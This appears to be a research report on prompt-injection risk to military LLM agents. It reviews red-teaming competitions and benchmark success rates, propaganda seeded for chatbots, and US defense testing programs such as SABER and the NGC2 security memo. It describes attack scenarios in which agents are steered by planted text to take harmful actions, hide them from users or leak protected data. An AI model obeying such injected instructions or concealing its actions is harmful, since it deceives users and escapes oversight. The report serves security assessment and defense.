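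Isolating a network blocks a flood of requests from the internet, but text already inside the network could still waste the system's resources. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe "sponge attacks", which use up computing power, memory or calls to other software. In one of their hypothetical cases, a small flaw makes a group of agents keep revising their plan and handing each other vague tasks until the system is overloaded. The agents then accept each other's errors as true, so the failure distorts information as well as interrupting service.

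### Injection and ordinary military deception

Armies have always tried to mislead each other, and false reports can now mislead agents too. According to Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, the Romans at Cannae could see almost all of Hannibal's troops. They lost because he had shaped how they interpreted what they saw. In 1944 the Allies persuaded the Germans to expect the invasion of France at the Pas-de-Calais instead of Normandy. In both cases the deceived commanders reached the wrong conclusion through their own reasoning.

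Deceptive content works on an agent in the same way, but an injection can work without making anything false look true. It contains instructions that may lead the agent to send a message or leave out a fact when nothing in the evidence supports doing so. A commander who checks the agent's conclusion against the original reports might therefore find a mismatch. The same check would not reveal a good deception, because the reports themselves would be false.

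According to an article in War on the Rocks, commanders often hesitate to attempt deception because it uses resources they could spend on fighting, and because it is worse than useless if the enemy sees through it. Posting text on a website takes very few resources by comparison.

Agents may also be easier to fool than people. Freestone argues that ordinary software accepts only correctly written commands, while people can be lied to but have natural defenses against it. An agent obeys commands as software does, but it takes them in ordinary language and lacks people's defenses. CEPA's *How to Make AI Tell the Truth* adds that people can stop to ask whether several reports come from independent sources, and that this safeguard disappears when machines act on what other machines write.

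Chinese military writers already treat an enemy's AI as a target. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) reports on their idea of "counter-AI warfare", which has three parts:

- attacks on data, such as false sensor readings and planted examples
- attacks on algorithms, using inputs designed to confuse a model
- attacks on computing power, from strikes on data centers to floods of electronic noise

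In an exercise at Zhurihe in the Gobi Desert, one side set out decoy guns and imitated the signatures of real units. The other side, using sensors and AI-assisted targeting, fired at the decoys, which revealed its positions, and it lost more than half of its firing units. This was physical deception of object-recognition systems and did not depend on an LLM following an instruction. The second part of the doctrine comes closest to prompt injection. Chinese companies know of prompt injection, since Tencent Cloud sells tools to block it.

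Interest in manipulating military AI extends beyond China to Western writers. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI-Induced Fog of War* (2026) considers false material made for an enemy's machines to read, including data that confuses tracking software. Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States secretly corrupt the training data of its adversaries' military AI. Both are more about deception or poisoning than about instructions planted in an agent's context.

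### Propaganda written for chatbots

The clearest public evidence that a state's supporters write for LLMs comes from the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of items. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, concludes that the network is "almost certainly intended" to shape the answers of certain models. The network's pages are deceptive content, because they contain false claims rather than instructions to a model. They can reach a chatbot through a web search or through the web text used to train its model. A chatbot's operator can block a known site from searches, but removing the site's influence from a trained model requires expensive retraining.

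DFRLab looked for this material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the billions of pages in the archive, and developers filter what they take from it. Most Pravda articles were too recent to be in the training data of the model DFRLab tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers used an older article from the Russian state outlet RT that made false claims about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. When they gave the model the article's first sentence, it reproduced the rest almost word for word.

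Publishing large amounts of propaganda does not guarantee that a model will learn it. The model could not reproduce text from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. Common Crawl archived many pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, without their text, because the pages load it with a script that the archive's software does not run.

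Studies differ widely on how often chatbots repeat false Kremlin-linked claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* asked four chatbots 13 questions based on such claims in April 2025, repeating them from two countries for a total of 416 answers. Only 5% supported the false claims, and 8% cited Pravda sites, usually while casting doubt on them. The study criticized an earlier figure of 33% from the company NewsGuard, partly because it included some answers that identified the claims as disinformation.

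The British think tank Demos tested five models on 50 claims from articles by a sanctioned Russian organization that poses as a human rights group. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that 16.6% of the answers treated the material in ways that could serve propaganda, while 52% rejected or debunked it. OpenAI replied that Demos had tested a retired OpenAI model. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, December 2026) announced a larger automated audit, which found that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. When the chatbots did give the Kremlin's view, they questioned it more than half the time.

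The highest figures come from questions about subjects that the mainstream press hardly covers. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately tested such subjects and found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated false or contested claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers. In the April 2025 study, nearly all citations of Pravda sites likewise appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. The study attributed this more to "data voids", a lack of reliable sources, than to deliberate manipulation. But an adversary can create or fill a data void, so both explanations can be true.

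This matters for intelligence because analysts often ask narrow questions about places and events with little reliable coverage. The low averages for public chatbots are therefore a poor guide to how a military agent would do on them. None of these studies tested a military system, and an agent with access to secret reports may have better sources to compare.

### The search for a confirmed attack

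Four searches of news, the web and research papers on prompt injection and military agents found no confirmed injection against an agent deployed by an armed force. The search terms were not specific to incidents, so the searches could have missed a short or obscure report.

The sources that come closest to documenting an attack on a military system are warnings. Current and former officers told Defense News that adversaries would probably use prompt injection, but the article reports no such attack on a military system. It also cites Microsoft's finding that adversaries are using the method more often against AI systems in general. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that researchers have observed in experiments the technical failures their memo describes. Cody acknowledges in a September 2026 opinion article, *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness*, that the spread of GenAI.mil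 had not yet led to a catastrophic breach. But an injection could succeed without causing a catastrophe, and Cody had no inside knowledge of the portal's security record.

The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that none has occurred. An armed force has good reason to keep a successful attack secret, and it may not recognize one. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners note that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, that their logs are long and repetitive, and that the same request can lead to different actions. LLMs also make errors when no one is attacking them, so an investigator who finds a misleading summary may mistake it for an ordinary one. Freestone advises armies to assume that an adversary will compromise these systems at some point, and to keep agents from issuing orders or interacting directly with command systems.

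## How often does prompt injection succeed against current agents?

Public measurements of prompt injection come from tests of commercial models on civilian tasks. In some tests, the most resistant models now withstand more than 99% of single attempts, but attackers allowed repeated attempts have succeeded against every model in the largest tests. Results are usually reported as an attack success rate, which some researchers calculate as the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and others as the share of tasks in which at least one attempt works.

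### The Gray Swan competition

In late 2025, the AI security company Gray Swan held a three-week public competition, with $40,000 in prizes, in which people tried to steer agents running on 13 leading models from nine companies. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made 271,588 attempts and that about 3% of them (8,648) succeeded. The research team included staff from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the UK AI Security Institute, and several of the companies whose models the contestants attacked.

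In each of the 41 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task, such as sorting email or reviewing code, and a contestant could add text to one item the agent would read. Contestants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action they had to cause. The agent then had one turn, in which it could make several tool calls. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. Software checked the tool calls, and an automated judge graded the answer. In one scenario, a user asked about urgent email, and the contestant had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A military agent that left a warning out of an intelligence summary would fail in the same way.

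Attacks succeeded in 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% of about 19,600 against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant. Opus 4.5 looks much weaker if one counts scenarios instead of attempts, since contestants beat it at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results. They beat Gemini 2.5 Pro at least once in all 37. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate, so the contestants showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked.

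Attacks succeeded most often against agents that called specialized tools (4.8% of attempts), followed by agents that operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard (3.1%) and programming agents (2.5%).

More capable models do not reliably resist prompt injection better. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between resistance and scores on a difficult science test, and with 13 models it could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about the same on that test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The way each company trained its models seemed to matter more. A buyer therefore needs to look at injection tests specifically, and CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions like this one for comparing models.

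The contestants could read the conversation and watch the result, which most real attackers cannot do. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also ran most models without extended reasoning, which may have made some easier to manipulate.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues tried 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 of its models and two others. Of these attacks, 2.5% worked against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Most of the rates are higher than those in the competition because every attack in the set had already worked on at least one model.

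Attacks transferred mainly from strong models to weak ones. The 44 attacks in the set that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that models from different companies share some weaknesses.

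This affects any armed force that changes suppliers, as the US Department of Defense did when it replaced Claude in Maven. An adversary who had found attacks that worked on the old model might not have to start again, especially if the new model was less resistant. Nobody has published a test of this on a military system.

### Models released in 2026

Early tests used a fixed list of attacks. In one test cited in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, an agent based on GPT-4 followed the attacker's instructions in about a quarter of cases. By mid-2025 such lists, including the widely used AgentDojo benchmark, had largely stopped working on new models. Researchers now prefer human or automated attackers that adapt. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan held five more rounds of its competition with new models between the first quarter and August 2026, and then a three-week bug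 bounty on complete commercial agents.

OpenAI published two kinds of results for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an internal test in which an automated attacker supplies the planted instructions. The share of attempts that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successes fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. However, OpenAI also trains its models against this kind of attacker, and a model should do well against attacks like those it has practiced on.

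In an outside test, Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its early 2026 competitions. It estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, averaged across scenarios, was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) had reported that GPT-5.6 resisted direct injection better than attacks arriving through tools and outside content. Most adversaries would have to use these indirect routes to reach a military agent.

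OpenAI also tested whether an agent would obey messages that appeared to come from other agents. It gave the agent access to a simulated message board where posts urged it to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed these instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

Anthropic also reported in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model had the best result so far on a Gray Swan injection benchmark. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat its predecessor, Opus 5, on every injection test in the document. But Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, so resistance to injection and refusal of harmful requests can evidently change in different directions. Anthropic has since announced two newer models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026),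 and these results may not hold for them.

Attacks from the Gray Swan competition succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, but Google's own researchers got less reassuring results with a stronger automated attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026), they built 100 scenarios in which the attacker had to make the agent call a specific tool unrelated to the user's request. An attack counted as successful only if the agent called that tool with almost exactly the required inputs.

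Kurakin and colleagues chose the tool calls at random, so the calls were not necessarily harmful. They wanted to measure whether a model accepted the attacker's instruction, and a model that had accepted it might still refuse a dangerous action. This method suits military questions well, since leaving out a report or contacting a colleague would not look dangerous either.

The attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models, in 13% of scenarios within the first 150 attempts and in 34% within the full budget of 320. Over the full budget, it succeeded in 90% of scenarios against Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 99% against each of three models that anyone can download (Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash). The tests ran without Google's defenses outside the model, so Google's finished products should do better.

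The success rate depended heavily on the attacking model. When Kurakin and colleagues used weaker models to attack Gemini 4 Argon, the attacks succeeded in few or no scenarios within 150 attempts. When they used Gemini 4 Argon to attack itself, the attacks succeeded in 13% of scenarios. A model that looks secure today may therefore become less secure as attackers get better models, even if it doesn't change.

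Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok are all in military use, as Claude was. The evidence for Grok is older. In the tests of attacks that carry over, Grok 4 ranked with OpenAI's models, behind Claude. All of these results are for commercial versions. In public accounts of Maven and GenAI.mil, officials name the products but generally not the exact versions or safeguards, so outsiders cannot match a published success rate to either system.

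### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

In many tests the user's request contains everything the agent needs to plan its actions. An agent can then do well by ignoring any guidance in the material it retrieves. Wang and colleagues built a benchmark called AgentPI for tasks in which the agent cannot do this, because its next step depends on what it finds. It covers five kinds of task:

- calling a tool that the user has named, where the attacker wants a different one
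- copying a detail, such as an account number or file name, into the next tool call
- choosing between two actions according to a condition, such as the weather
- comparing or calculating, for example to find the lowest of several values
- following the instructions in a document that the user has told the agent to obey

Wang and colleagues tested eight defenses on these tasks. The best defenses stopped nearly all attempts to switch tools or abuse a document that the user had told the agent to obey. They did much worse when the attacker changed a copied detail, a condition or a comparison. The agent then made a permitted tool call for the wrong reason or with the wrong details, so the defenses had nothing obvious to block.

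Decision support consists largely of such tasks. An agent that ranks targets has to compare reports and copy details from them, so this kind of attack could change the ranking without causing the agent to take a forbidden action. However, some of AgentPI's attacks, such as a false weather report, are deceptive content rather than injections.

Wang and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so AgentPI's attack success rates are not a reliable estimate for 2026 models. The benchmark is more useful for showing which kinds of task are hardest to protect.

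### Information disclosed through tool calls

In August 2026 Dong and colleagues measured how often agents pass on information that they are allowed to see but should not share. They tested five configurations of DeepSeek and Claude models. Each model prepared a product offer for an invented customer whose age, gender, income bracket and occupation it could see. The researchers planted text to pressure the model into including those details. They combined six levels of pressure with four privacy policies, from no restriction to a strict ban, for 24 sessions per configuration and 120 in all.

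A session counted as a disclosure if a protected detail appeared in the tool call that the model proposed. This happened in half of the 120 sessions, and the rate for individual models ranged from 20.8% to 75.0%. Sessions with a disclosure revealed an average of 3.25 of the profile's four details.

Written rules reduced disclosure but did not prevent it. Models disclosed information in 40 of the 90 sessions where a policy restricted disclosure. Under the strictest policy, the two DeepSeek configurations disclosed nothing, while the three Claude configurations disclosed information in 8 of 18 sessions. This contrasts with CAISI's finding that DeepSeek models are easier to hijack than leading American ones. Six sessions per model at each policy level are too few to support a new ranking, but the results suggest that a model can resist one kind of manipulation well and another badly.

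The customers were fictional, and the software recorded each tool call without sending it. The experiment therefore measured what models tried to send, and a real system could still block the message. On a classified network, the same weakness could leak information between users with different clearances.

### Why the rates cannot be compared

The success rates above range from zero to 99%, partly because the models differ and partly because the researchers measured different things.

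| Test | Attacker | What the rate counts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | People who could see the conversation | Attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, internal test | Automated attacker | Attempts | 0.21% |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan test | Attacks from earlier competitions | Chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Kurakin and colleagues, Gemini 4 Argon | Automated attacker with up to 320 attempts | Scenarios | 34% |
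| Dong and colleagues, five configurations | Prepared text at six levels of pressure | Sessions | 20.8% to 75.0% |

The 8.5% figures for GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 2.5 Pro measure different things. Astra's is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, while Gemini's is the success rate for single attempts. If the attempts against Gemini had been independent, 15 of them would have had about a 74% chance of producing at least one success, compared with 8.5% for Astra.

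The same model can have very different rates in different tests. SecurityWeek reported in 2025 that one automated attack succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5 in an email scenario, several times the rate for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the competition. The attacker in that test kept refining its attempts, whereas the competition's rate includes all contestants' failed attempts.

Definitions of success also differ. Most of Gray Swan's scenarios required the agent to hide what it had done, which lowers the measured success rate, while Kurakin and colleagues ignored the agent's final answer. Some tests include a company's outer safeguards, while others switch them off. Old attacks also become less useful for testing, because Gray Swan gives each company the attacks that worked on its models so that it can improve them, and a later model may resist those attacks without resisting new ones equally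 well. Comparisons are most informative when one team runs the same attacks on several models at about the same time, as Gray Swan did with Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt offers little protection against an attacker who can try many times. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and that no attempt affects another. The chance that one attempt fails is 1 − *p*, and the chance that all of *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

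1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Ten attempts would give a chance of just under 10%, and 300 would give 95%.

The formula also shows why it matters what a published rate measures. Digital Applied (2026) reports a 0.41% success rate from Anthropic's documentation for attacks on Claude Fable 5 as a programming agent, with 200 attempts per scenario. The figure alone doesn't show whether 0.41% is the share of attempts that succeeded or the share of scenarios in which at least one did. If it is the share of attempts, 200 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 56% of the time. If it is the share of scenarios, the attacker almost never succeeded, even with 200 attempts.

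Real attempts are not independent, partly because some tasks are much easier to attack than others, so the formula gives only a rough estimate. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) discusses Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer screen. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have been 86% after ten attempts and nearly 100% well before 200. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. The attacker probably succeeded early in the easy scenarios and kept failing in the hard ones.

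An attacker that learns from failed attempts can become more likely to succeed with each new one. The attacker that Kurakin and colleagues built beat Gemini 4 Argon in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts. At a constant rate, it would have reached about 26% by 320 attempts, but it reached 34%. The difference is only eight scenarios out of 100, but it is what one would expect if the attacker was learning.

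The tests also generally leave out what defenders learn. A security team that notices the early attempts can block their source or correct the weakness. Nor do the tests measure how often anyone attacks a real agent. The 63% chance of success in the example applies only if an attacker makes 100 attempts, and most of the documents an agent reads contain no attack.

### What civilian tests leave out

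None of these tests used military material. Gray Swan's scenarios involved shops, health care, finance, home automation and software. Kurakin and colleagues' tools covered 53 subjects, from recipes to banking. Intercepted messages and intelligence reports may be harder for a model to handle safely. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that programming agents resisted attacks best in the competition partly because those scenarios resembled the models' safety training. If they are right, a model may be easier to manipulate when it works with specialist data that few developers have seen.

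The tools in a command system add further uncertainty, because none of these tests included them. The competition measured whether an agent would misuse the tools it was given, such as a mailbox or a code repository.

The attackers also had fewer resources than a hostile state. They competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks, while an intelligence service could spend far more and work on one target for years. Success rates rose with more attempts and a stronger attacking model, and a state could pay for both. But a state might know less about its target than the contestants, who saw the agent's conversation and learned immediately whether an attack had worked. Someone who plants text for a military agent may never find out whether the agent read it. The published data therefore cannot show whether the military rate is higher or lower than the civilian one.

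Most of the tests also measure whether the agent takes a harmful action. In 39 of Gray Swan's 41 scenarios, an attack could succeed only if the agent carried out the harmful action, which software can check. A slanted summary or ranking involves no such action, so to test for slant, experts would first have to agree on what a sound assessment of the same reports looks like. AgentPI's comparison tasks come closest to such a test, but they have simple right answers, which intelligence questions often lack.

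## What have defense red teams published?

A red team attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before an enemy does. Searches of American sources found no published test of prompt injection against an LLM agent in military use. The material released by the US Department of Defense or obtained by journalists concerns chatbots, self-driving vehicles, weapons in general and one command system. The searches did not cover the department's Inspector General, British or NATO testing, or contractors' reports in general, so published tests may exist in those sources.

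| Who tested | System | Main public result | Were LLM agents included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDAO, early 2024 | Open-source chatbots | None in the press accounts | No, chatbots only |
| CDAO and Humane Intelligence, reported January 2025 | Three LLMs in two medical uses | More than 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases | No tool use reported |
| DARPA's SABER program, contracts from February 2026 | Ground vehicles and drones | None found | No |
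| Army security official, September 2025 | Prototype command system | "Very high risk" | Not in the quoted passages |
| Pentagon test office, fiscal year 2025 | Weapons and military software | 6 of 12 systems judged survivable | The figure covers systems of all kinds |

### The CDAO's crowdsourced exercises

The CDAO has looked for flaws in LLMs by crowdsourcing, inviting many people to test a system instead of hiring a few specialists. Its first exercise, which ran from 29 January to 27 February 2024, was a bounty, a contest that rewards people for reporting flaws. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024), participants looked for "unknown areas of risk" in LLMs, beginning with open-source chatbots, and for ways bias might affect the department's work. The companies ConductorAI and Bugcrowd ran the exercise, and the CDAO promised a second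 without giving a date.

Bugcrowd, one of the contractors, described the companies' work in a press release as the first public adversarial testing of LLMs for bias on the department's behalf. This is the company's own claim, and it covers only bias. A chatbot can treat groups of people differently without being attacked, so a search for bias can miss prompt injection.

The second public exercise tested LLMs for use in military medicine. The CDAO announced on 2 January 2025 that it had completed a pilot with Humane Intelligence, a technology nonprofit, under its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming Assurance Program. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They compared three popular LLMs in two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and serving as a medical advice chatbot.

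The department announced "over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases", as quoted by Perez of the news site MeriTalk. Perez shortened this to more than 800 vulnerabilities in the opening sentence, but the count also covered biases, which can harm a patient without an attacker exploiting them. The department called the findings "potential", so the total may include unconfirmed reports.

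The total averages about four findings per participant. Readers can't convert it into an attack success rate because neither Perez nor Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* reports how many attempts the participants made. They also don't name the three models, separate the vulnerabilities from the biases, or describe how serious the findings were, so a buyer could not use the published result to choose between the models.

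Of the two uses, summarizing notes is more like intelligence work, because the model reads a document that somebody else wrote. But the published accounts do not mention instructions planted in the notes or describe the model using tools in either case. The pilot also ended eleven months before GenAI.mil opened, so it could not have tested the agents that the department's staff have since built there.

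The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future suppliers. Matthew Johnson, who led the pilot, said it would produce "a mass of testing data" and help the department check possible remedies. That data could be more useful to the department than the published total, especially if it records which prompts caused which failures.

### SABER and attacks on military vehicles

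The most ambitious public program is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research. Researchers showed as early as 2014 that attackers can manipulate an AI system by controlling its input. DARPA says on its program page, *SABER*, that most such attacks have occurred in simulations or controlled test settings, and that the risks on a battlefield "remain largely unknown".

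Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, set out the program's hypothesis for potential contractors. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who managed SABER, proposed that a red team with a certain combination of methods would assess AI-enabled battlefield systems more effectively than a team without it. The combination has four parts:

- physical methods, such as placing a printed pattern where a vehicle's camera will see it
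- adversarial AI, which means designing inputs or training data to make a model fail
- cyber methods, such as breaking into the software that carries or stores a system's data
- electronic warfare, which interferes with signals and sensors

The red team may use a break-in or a jammer to reach the AI, but the attack counts only if it affects the AI or the data and software the AI depends on. Bastian identified eight places where this could happen, from the surroundings where a vehicle collects its training data to the link that feeds new images to the finished model. In an interview for SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, he criticized earlier work for focusing too heavily on the model.

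SABER has two nine-month exercises, each with experiments at the end of the first, third, sixth and ninth months. In the first exercise, the red team tries to slow a self-driving ground vehicle as it crosses difficult terrain. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail on reconnaissance and strike missions. DARPA scores the red team's effectiveness, *R*, as follows:

*R* = 1 / (*θ*ₚ*P* + *θ*ₜ*T* + *θ*꜀*C*)

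*P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle that normally averages 20 kilometers an hour averages only 10 under attack, *P* is 0.5. *T* and *C* are the time and cost of producing the attack, each converted to a common scale, and the three *θ* values are weights that add up to one. A red team scores higher when it does more damage, works faster or spends less. DARPA wants a score 20% above the starting level by the third experiment and 40% above it by the fourth.

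This formula measures the red team's progress, not the vehicle's safety. A team could raise its score by producing the same attack more cheaply, even if the vehicle became no easier to stop. If DARPA published only *R*, readers would not know how often the attacks worked.

DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) announced the 24-month SABER program, and the agency told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award to a unit of the defense company BAE Systems on 1 February 2026. GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) gives the value of that award as $3,888,370. GovContractFinder also lists another SABER award of the same date for about $4.7 million, without naming the contractor.

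One search found no published results from SABER. If the program began with those awards and took the planned four months to prepare, the ground vehicle exercise would end around February 2027 and the drone exercise late that year. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a program at the Secret level in which contractors need the agency's approval before they publish anything.

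### What SABER can teach about LLM agents

SABER will not measure how LLM agents respond to attack. When a potential bidder asked whether LLMs or other language-driven systems were in scope, DARPA answered "No" and said the focus was on discriminative AI. Such systems sort or label their input instead of generating text. A typical task is recognizing a vehicle in an image. The agency also excluded cyberattacks on the command-and-control nodes of the force under test.

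Bastian told SIGNAL Media that industry was already red-teaming LLMs and other generative AI but was not looking at older kinds of machine learning in battlefield systems, which partly explains this choice. The division of labor makes sense for vehicles, but the public industry tests, such as the Gray Swan competition, use civilian tasks. So neither SABER nor the published industry tests cover LLM agents inside command systems.

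Some of SABER's methods could still help test such an agent. The program varies how much the red team knows, from full access to the system to almost none. The same comparison for LLM agents would show how much the civilian success rates depend on what the attacker can see. SABER also varies how much its attackers must avoid detection, and it targets the combined performance of the machine and the person supervising it. For an intelligence agent, a comparable test would follow a planted message from the incoming report to the analyst's decision.

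DARPA also told bidders that experience with red-teaming LLMs might transfer to SABER. The red team would share its findings with the vehicles' owners, but developing defenses and making the vehicles more robust were outside the program.

### The Army's memo on its new command system

The clearest public criticism of a specific command system concerns Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), and it comes from a document that the Army did not publish. NGC2 is a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders with real-time data. The Army's plans for AI in command decisions, described by Heininger (2025), are closely tied to it. Reuters reported that the defense company Anduril won a $100 million contract for a prototype, with Palantir and Microsoft among its partners (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). According to the same story, Anduril boasted that it had a version working in a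 field test eight weeks later.

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for authorizing the NGC2 prototype, signed a memo about its security. Breaking Defense obtained the memo, and Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* reported that Chiulli had found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance". Stone of Reuters quoted passages in which Chiulli warned that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing, or verify that the software was secure. Chiulli wanted the Army to treat the platform as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain lasting access without detection.

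The memo is a security assessment by an authorizing official, and the quoted passages do not concern LLMs, but each of these weaknesses would make an injected agent more dangerous. An agent could reveal more if the platform did not limit what it could read. Without records of user activity, investigators would struggle to identify the document that carried the injected instructions. An attacker could also plant instructions in unverified software.

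The Army said it had since reduced several of the risks. Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and a Palantir spokesperson told Reuters that "no vulnerabilities were found in the Palantir platform". These are contractors' claims about their own products. Palantir's statement is also compatible with Chiulli's warning, which covered the whole platform and the other companies' applications running on it.

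On 30 September 2025, Anduril published an article on its website praising NGC2's performance in a live-fire exercise at Fort Carson, Colorado, where soldiers fired 26 missions with howitzers. The exercise was not a test of security, and a system that passes orders to the guns reliably can still let an intruder read or change them.

In June 2026 the Army chose Anduril, working with Palantir, to lead the common data layer for NGC2 (Breaking Defense, 2026). This was the Army's first major contract for the system beyond the prototype. The award does not show that the Army had corrected everything in Chiulli's memo.

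### Weapons testers and auditors

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) independently judges whether new military systems work in realistic conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) assesses whether 12 systems could survive attack. It rates six survivable, two partly survivable and four not survivable, mainly because of vulnerability to cyberattack. The figures combine very different systems, so they are not an estimate of how well an LLM agent would survive attack.

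The report is more useful as evidence of the limits of testing. DOT&E considered the tests adequate for 16 of the 26 systems whose testing it reviewed, partly adequate for six and inadequate for four. The limitations it listed included networks or subsystems that cyber testers were not allowed to attack. If a command agent reads from such a network, testers cannot learn whether an intruder on that network could plant text for the agent to read.

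A separate DOT&E entry, *Joint Cyber Warfighting Architecture (JCWA)*, covers the systems that US Cyber Command uses for its operations. Nobody ran an operational test of all the systems together in fiscal year 2025, although the command continued to field individual parts after limited testing. Testing parts separately is a particular problem for agents, because an injection may enter through one program and cause harm through another.

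DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* also calls for more trained cyber red teams and for expertise in AI-based methods of attack and defense. It adds that measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems requires staff who understand software integration and data analysis. According to Bertuca (2025), in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, the previous year's report raised similar concerns that testers lacked suitable facilities, tools and expertise for AI and other new technologies.

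While DOT&E was asking for this expertise, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). DOT&E had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. Its Cyber Assessment Program recovered better than most of the office, falling from ten positions to five, then rising to nine.

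DOT&E's oversight list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because some programs had finished testing or ended. The reorganization also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route for buying new systems. GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with undocumented flaws, but it did not identify a case of this happening. The department's agents may not be on the list, since GenAI.mil, for example, is office software rather than a weapon.

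A separate GAO report from December 2025 made 13 recommendations on weapons testing in general, such as involving testers earlier in plans to buy a system. The Defense Department fully agreed with seven of them.

### Is the testing secret, or has little of it happened?

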